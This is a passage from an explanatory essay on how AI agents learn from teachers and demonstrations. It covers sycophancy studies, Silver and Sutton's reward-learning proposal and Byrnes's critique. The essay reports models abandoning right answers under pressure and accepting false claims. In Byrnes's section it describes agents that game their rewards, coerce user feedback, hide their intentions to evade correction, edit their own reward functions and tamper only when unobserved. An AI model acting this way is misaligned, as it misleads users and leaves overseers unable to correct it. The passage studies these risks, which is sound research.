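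This doesn't prove that the trained students are gullible. The teachers were fallible language models, so some of their explanations were probably wrong, although neither study measured how often. In another dialogue that Klissarov and colleagues print, the teacher objects to a term in the student's equation, and the student at least appears to check the objection before accepting it. The student first decides that its equation was correct, then tries a different scale, finds that the term drops out and accepts the correction.

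The February students also earned reward for correct answers, not for pleasing anyone. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how training on human approval can make a model agree with false claims, if the people who rate its answers prefer agreement. But removing approval from the reward may not be enough, because a model may already be sycophantic when it starts learning from a teacher. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three open models through their training and found that sycophancy was mostly in place before training on preferences, which increased it in only four of nine comparisons.

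### Training on corrections and accepting false ones

The nearest equivalent to a February student that has been given a wrong hint is a system for finding moments in video, described in *Interactive Episodic Memory with User Feedback* (2026). Its developers trained it only with correct hints, then tested it on searches it had already failed. After a wrong hint, it found the right moment less than 1% of the time. After three correct hints, this rose to 22.6%, about the same as without the wrong one. The damage was temporary, but the test did not include searches the system had got right at first, so it doesn't show whether a wrong hint would have made it abandon a correct answer.

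Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, tested this more directly. They asked Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, science questions with definite answers, responded to each answer with criticism, a neutral request to check or support, and let it answer again. The responses contained no new facts, and right answers could also meet with criticism. When the researchers rewarded only the correctness of the last answer, the model made more good corrections but also abandoned more right answers:

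| Reward in training | Wrong to right (% of questions) | Right to wrong (% of questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.78 | 2.68 |
| Last answer only | 3.89 | 3.72 |
| Kind of change | 7.54 | 3.33 |
| Kind of change, with adjusted weights | 7.27 | 2.17 |
| As above, with more emphasis on the second answer | 8.11 | 1.68 |

The last-answer reward penalized abandoning a right answer, because the last answer was then wrong, but it gave the same reward for keeping a right answer as for correcting a wrong one. Xu and colleagues instead gave 1 point for a correction, 0.6 for keeping a right answer, −0.1 for staying wrong and −1 for abandoning a right answer. After training with these rewards, the model made far more corrections and abandoned fewer right answers than before. The changes under the last-answer reward were only about one percentage point each, so they are weak evidence that such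 rewards make a model more likely to abandon right answers, but they suggest that such rewards won't reliably train it to keep them. The complete system also used another model to settle the final answer, which raised corrections to 13.54% but also raised the rate of abandoning right answers to 4.58%.

In *Thinking Outside the Box*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models written plans for solving a task. Good plans helped in 8 of 12 combinations of recent model and task, while misleading plans did harm in all 12. The models usually did worse when a good plan became misleading partway through than when it just stopped, so they had trouble noticing that the plan had gone wrong.

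Wang and colleagues then trained a small model on misleading plans only, the reverse of the February studies. Before training, a good plan raised the model's score on a mathematics competition by 13.3 points and a bad one lowered it by 20. After the model learned to imitate correct solutions despite bad plans, a bad plan lowered its score by only 6.7 points, but a good plan also lowered it, by 3.3. Reinforcement learning restored part of the benefit of good plans, but also much of the harm from bad ones. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) had already found that training a model only to resist bad persuasion made it worse at accepting good persuasion, and vice versa. Training on a mixture of the two gave the best overall results.

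### When a model can check what it is told

Part of the trade-off may come from giving models too little space to reason. Lee asked small open models multiple-choice questions, then objected to every reply without giving a reason and asked "Are you sure?". With only 96 tokens (short pieces of text) for its response, one model, Qwen3-4B, corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

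Lee also tried to make the model less likely to change its answers by adjusting its internal activity while it answered without reasoning. This stopped it from abandoning right answers, but also from correcting nearly all of its wrong ones. Without reasoning, the model seems to have had one general tendency to change its answers, which the adjustment suppressed.

More capable models also give way mostly when they can't check a claim. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had a scripted user insist on a wrong answer for three turns to eight recent models with reasoning switched off. The models eventually accepted 1.3% of false claims about well-known facts, but 29.7% in logic puzzles where refuting the answer meant combining many clues. They gave way in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't solve and 3.5% of those about puzzles they could.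 Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, also took the test with maximum reasoning, and neither accepted a wrong answer to these puzzles.

This is encouraging for corrections in mathematics and code, the subjects of the February studies, because a capable model can often check them. However, *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models accepted objections more often when these included reasoning, even if the reasoning was wrong. The teachers in the February studies nearly always gave reasons, so their students had plenty of practice in acting on explanations, but they never had to reject a deliberately false one.

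Much of what people want to tell an assistant can't be checked. When the user in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* pressed the models to endorse a personal choice related to mental health, the models did so in 77% of conversations. A reward for correct answers can't teach a model when to go along with such a choice and when to question it. Cook and colleagues say that extending their method to subjective tasks would need more nuanced ways to judge success, and that the method does not yet deal with people who change their minds during a conversation.

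## The arguments over whether these designs keep human guidance open

Some leading reinforcement learning researchers want agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. In their plan, people would mostly give feedback rather than demonstrations. Critics doubt that this feedback would keep such agents under control, and it is disputed whether training agents alongside demonstrators would help.

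### Silver and Sutton's proposal

David Silver, who worked on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, wrote the widely discussed essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that AI developers have nearly used up the human data that could still improve a strong agent, and that this data doesn't contain new theorems or technologies. In their view, an agent's own experience doesn't run out in this way, because a better agent gets into new situations and learns from them. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

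They also object to rewards based on a person's opinion of an action before anyone has seen its results. If an expert rates cake recipes by reading them, the agent can never discover a good recipe that the expert underrates. It would do better with a report from someone who has eaten the cake. People therefore remain part of the agent's experience, just as humans are part of the experience from which a dog learns.

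To let users steer the agent, Silver and Sutton suggest a second neural network that sets the reward. A user might ask for help getting fitter, and the network would combine signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction would then adjust the combination. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of signals x_i, and there are two problems to solve, one inside the other:

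$$\pi_w = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i w_i x_{i,t}\right], \qquad w^* = \arg\max_w F(\pi_w).$$

In the first problem, the agent finds the policy that earns the most reward under the weights w. The second problem is to find the weights whose policy gets the best feedback F from the user. Most of the learning happens in the first problem, where signals are plentiful, so a little human feedback could direct a lot of learning.

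This would be a channel for human guidance, but feedback in this scheme changes the reward itself, while the human demonstrator in GoalCycle3D changed how the agent pursued a fixed reward. If the office robot enters meeting rooms without knocking, the staff can complain until knocking earns reward, and further training will then strengthen the habit rather than weaken it. But the robot has to go through that training before its behavior changes, whereas an agent that learns in context can respond to a demonstration at once.

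Silver and Sutton accept that agents with long-term goals give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that agents that think less like humans may be harder to interpret. But they expect some safety benefits. An agent could notice that it was causing distress and change its behavior, and people could correct a bad reward by trial and error. They say this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

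Both researchers now have companies that pursue this approach. According to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026), Silver's company is worth $5 billion. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two of its investors, describes the planned system as "No pre-training. No imitation." Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

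### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align reinforcement-learning agents, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes argues that the proposed rewards would produce agents that are indifferent to people and cooperate only while it suits them.

The first problem is specification gaming, in which an agent earns reward in a way its developers didn't intend. An agent rewarded for the steps a fitness tracker records could take the tracker from its user and attach it to a paint shaker. Adding human feedback to the reward doesn't remove the problem, because the agent could then gain by forcing the user to give good feedback. In the formula above, F measures what the user reports, and a capable agent can influence that report.

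Byrnes interprets the two-level scheme as a small learning system that chooses weights for perhaps 100 measured quantities, and calls the result "a 100-dimensional snake pit". Byrnes argues that a clever way of choosing weights doesn't help if every set of weights would make a capable agent dangerous. The argument depends on the claim that every set is dangerous. Byrnes supports that claim with examples and a challenge to write down a reward function that an agent couldn't exploit, but doesn't prove it.

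The second problem is that correction by trial and error may stop working. At present, developers who see an agent misbehave can turn it off, change the reward and train it again. Byrnes expects this to work for some time, but to fail once agents can foresee the intervention and plan around it, for instance by hiding their intentions. Goal misgeneralization makes this worse. An agent judges a plan before acting, using its own learned estimate of value, and the reward can correct that estimate only after the agent has carried out the plan, which is too late if the plan was to edit the reward function.

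Sutton replied on X, and Byrnes answered there. In the comments on the post, a reader suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway to build extremely capable systems. Byrnes answered that ordinary debugging would probably fix the dishonesty of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model of the time, but that agents that rely much more on reinforcement learning are a different case. Silver is also more cautious than the essay might suggest. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says he doesn't claim to have the answers and that making such a system safe needs an enormous amount of research.

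Both sides predict well-behaved agents today, so such agents can't settle this dispute. A more useful experiment would place increasingly capable agents in a sealed simulation where user feedback adjusts their reward and nothing stops them from tampering with that feedback. If better planners tampered less, or stopped for good after one correction, Silver and Sutton's optimism would look more reasonable. If they tampered more, or learned to do it only when no one seemed to be watching, that would support Byrnes. Good behavior would still be weaker evidence than bad behavior, because a sufficiently capable agent might recognize the test.

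### The case for learning from people nearby

Silver and Sutton give demonstrations no special role in their plan. Bhoopchand and colleagues, who trained the agent in GoalCycle3D, think learning from others could be an important part of how AI develops. An agent like theirs, which needed no human data in training, could adapt to people in real time and learn skills that people have built up over generations, instead of rediscovering them.

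Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2023) make a broader argument in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*. Like Silver and Sutton, they think progress depends increasingly on generating new data. But they expect much of that data to come from interaction between agents, because competition, social learning and accumulated culture have driven innovation in nature.

In *Richard Sutton* (2025), the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel made a similar case to Sutton, using an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. To live off seals in the Arctic, people have to make bait, find the seal and prepare the meat so that it doesn't poison them. No one could reason all this out alone, so each generation copies its elders and makes small changes. Sutton agreed with this account, but called such learning "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning".

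Sutton also gave Patel reasons why AI might need to learn from others less than people do. A child has to learn about the world from scratch, but developers can copy what one AI has learned into the next, which Sutton thinks will matter much more than learning from people. AlphaZero improved on its predecessor, AlphaGo, by learning without human knowledge. Sutton also warned that outside knowledge could change or even destroy an AI that takes it in. He was talking about AIs that merge what their copies have learned, but the DeepMind agent showed a mild form of the same risk when it followed a misleading bot.

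However, one of Sutton's arguments favors learning from people. He holds that the world is too big for any training to prepare an agent for it. A new employee has to learn on the job what particular colleagues like, rather than what people like on average, and the obvious source is those colleagues. Sutton expects a continually learning agent to store this information in its weights, so he and the DeepMind team disagree less about whether agents should learn from the people around them than about whether agents need special training to do so.

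Researchers could compare the two approaches by having a person new to both agents teach each of them, one trained beside demonstrators and one that only keeps learning from reward. They would count how many demonstrations or corrections each agent needs before it does what the person wants, and check whether it still does so a week later. An agent that learns in context should respond sooner, but may forget when its memory resets. If the agent that keeps learning from reward needed almost as little teaching, there would be little reason to train agents beside demonstrators.

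### When the agent is better than its teacher

AlphaZero's success also suggests that a demonstrator who plays worse than the agent has little to teach it about winning. Reward still determines which behavior the agent keeps after training. In the simplest GoalCycle3D world, the agent eventually stopped relying on the bot because it could find the order of the spheres itself.

The office robot's search for the battery bin shows how a more capable robot can have less reason to watch people. With nine bins to try, a robot that guesses makes four mistakes on average, so it does better to watch a colleague if watching takes only as much time as two mistakes. A more experienced robot that can rule out six of the bins from their size and position makes only one mistake on average, so it does better to guess, even though the colleague knows as much as before.

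The argument is weaker for knowledge people have about themselves. A person who always loses to AlphaZero may still want a short game, and the program can't discover this by playing against itself. Assistance games depend on this kind of information. But people's private knowledge gives them influence only if the agent's reward depends on what they know. If the robot is rewarded only for emptying bins, it has no use for knowing that a colleague hates noise before ten o'clock.

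GoalCycle3D could be extended to separate the two kinds of knowledge. Each episode would have a hidden order of spheres, which the agent could find by experiment, and a hidden finishing place, which only the demonstrator's behavior would reveal. The agent would receive the reward for the finishing place only when the episode ended, too late to try another. The researchers would keep training long after the agent could find the order without the demonstrator bot, and measure CT separately for the order and the finishing place. CT for the order should fall toward zero. If CT for the finishing place stayed high, people could expect to keep their influence wherever they alone have the relevant information. If it also fell, the agent would be learning to ignore the demonstrator even when it still needed the information.

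### What an agent learns by watching

Even if an agent keeps watching people, it might learn a great deal about what they do without coming to want what they want. Byrnes gives the example of seeing a man called Ahmed queue and come away with ice cream. An observer learns that queueing is possible, that it leads to ice cream and that Ahmed wants some. None of this gives the observer a reason to queue unless it already wants ice cream. Understanding other minds doesn't change this, since hunters reason about what their prey will do without wanting what the prey wants.

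According to Byrnes, most people have an innate drive to fit in, so seeing Ahmed queue makes queueing seem a little more like the thing to do, especially if they admire him. Byrnes thinks an artificial agent would need something similar in its reward function, and that no one yet knows how to write it.

The simulations of *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* make it possible to see what passes from an expert to a learner that doesn't reason about minds at all. Besides the learners with a tendency to stay near the expert, there was a second group that copied in a different way. Whenever such a learner saw the expert take an action a in a place s, it raised its own estimate of that action's value:

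$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \kappa,$$

where κ is a fixed bonus. "Value" here means the total reward that the learner expects, so it isn't a moral term.

This simple rule was enough to bring the learners up to the expert's level while the expert was there, and they kept performing well after it left. By the end, their estimates were closer to the expert's than those of lone learners, particularly near the rewards. Learners that also kept a map of where each action led ended up with a map closer to the expert's. Copying took the learners to the places that mattered, and they learned much of the rest from their own experience there, without inferring the expert's estimates or map.

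In a second experiment, the researchers swapped two of the rewards after the expert had gone. The learners' scores dropped at first, because the values they had copied now led them to the wrong places. Those with a map then recovered by learning from their own rewards. They had gained useful knowledge of their world by watching the expert, and could still learn to make different choices.

The update rule explains why. Each time the learner takes an action, it moves its estimate a fraction α of the way toward the value that its own experience supports, q. If watching had raised the estimate by e above q, and the value of what follows stays the same, then after n tries the remaining excess is

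$$Q_n - q = (1-\alpha)^n e.$$

If α is 0.1, a value invented for illustration, 12% is left after 20 tries. A preference that came purely from watching therefore fades as the learner practices. Choices that don't affect reward may be an exception. When two routes to a reward were equally good, the learners settled on one and never updated their estimates for the other, so an early demonstration might fix such a choice permanently.

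In these simulations, the expert and the learner had the same rewards, so similar values don't show that the learner took on someone else's aims. In Borsa and colleagues' fruit experiment, where the two had conflicting aims, the learner used what it saw against the expert.

Researchers could test whether an agent has learned more than facts from a demonstrator by penalizing it for copying what it saw. The demonstrator would do a task in a particular way, such as knocking before entering a room. Once the demonstrator had left, the agent would lose a small amount of reward each time it did the same, and the researchers would gradually raise that amount. An agent that had learned only facts should stop as soon as it noticed the penalty. People often wouldn't, since humans copy even actions that serve no purpose, while chimpanzees tend to go straight for the goal. If an agent trained beside demonstrators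 kept copying despite the penalty in situations unlike its training, this would be evidence against Byrnes's view that watching changes only what an agent knows.

### Training on human demonstrations instead

If the aim is an agent that people can teach by showing it something, developers could train for that directly. They would collect pairs of demonstrations of the same task, give the network one of them as context, C, and train it to predict the actions in the other by minimizing

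$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, C),$$

where h_t is what the robot has observed and done so far. This is behavior cloning with an example to follow, and if the training tasks vary enough, the result is in-context imitation.

Training a network to match recorded human actions avoids two difficulties of learning from reward. An untrained agent rewarded only for getting through a locked door learns nothing until it succeeds, whereas every recorded action provides a training signal. The network also can't improve its training score by switching to a better method than the demonstrator's, because the score depends only on matching what people did.

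*MimicDroid* (2025) shows that the recordings needn't be carefully staged. It trains a humanoid robot's policy on videos of people freely handling objects, by pairing clips of similar actions and learning to predict the movements in one from the other. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys a large body of work with the same aim. Its example is a packing robot that can already grasp every part but needs a demonstration to know the order. Some of the methods it covers feed the demonstration directly into the policy. Others work out how the demonstrated movement should change for new objects, predict what the scene should look like next, or choose from existing skills.

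Robots can therefore learn to follow new demonstrations without being trained beside a demonstrator. Supporters of the DeepMind approach can reply that this depends on collected human data, which their agent did not use. Videos of people at play are cheaper to make than recordings of people operating robots by remote control, but people still have to record them. Huang and colleagues say that these robots rely on broad earlier training for perception and control, and that what a robot can do with a demonstration depends on the relationships it encountered in training.

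Dependence on human demonstrators may help keep an agent open to human guidance. Byrnes thinks the apparent kindness of the language models of 2025 was some evidence of real good nature, because those models learned most of their behavior from human text. An agent trained only on reward would not learn its behavior from people. But a robot that imitates people has trouble surpassing them. If its developers then use reinforcement learning to improve it, it will again gain by ignoring people whenever its own methods earn more reward.

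A fair comparison would therefore have to continue past the first stage of training. Researchers could train one robot on human recordings and another alongside expert bots until both followed new demonstrations equally well, then train both further on reward alone. At intervals, they would apply a test that Huang and colleagues recommend, which changes only the demonstration, keeps the scene the same, and checks whether the robot's behavior changes to match. If the robot trained on human recordings kept responding to demonstrations for longer, the recordings would be worth collecting for anyone who wants to go on guiding it. If both robots stopped responding at about the same point, how they first learned to imitate would matter less than the later training on reward.
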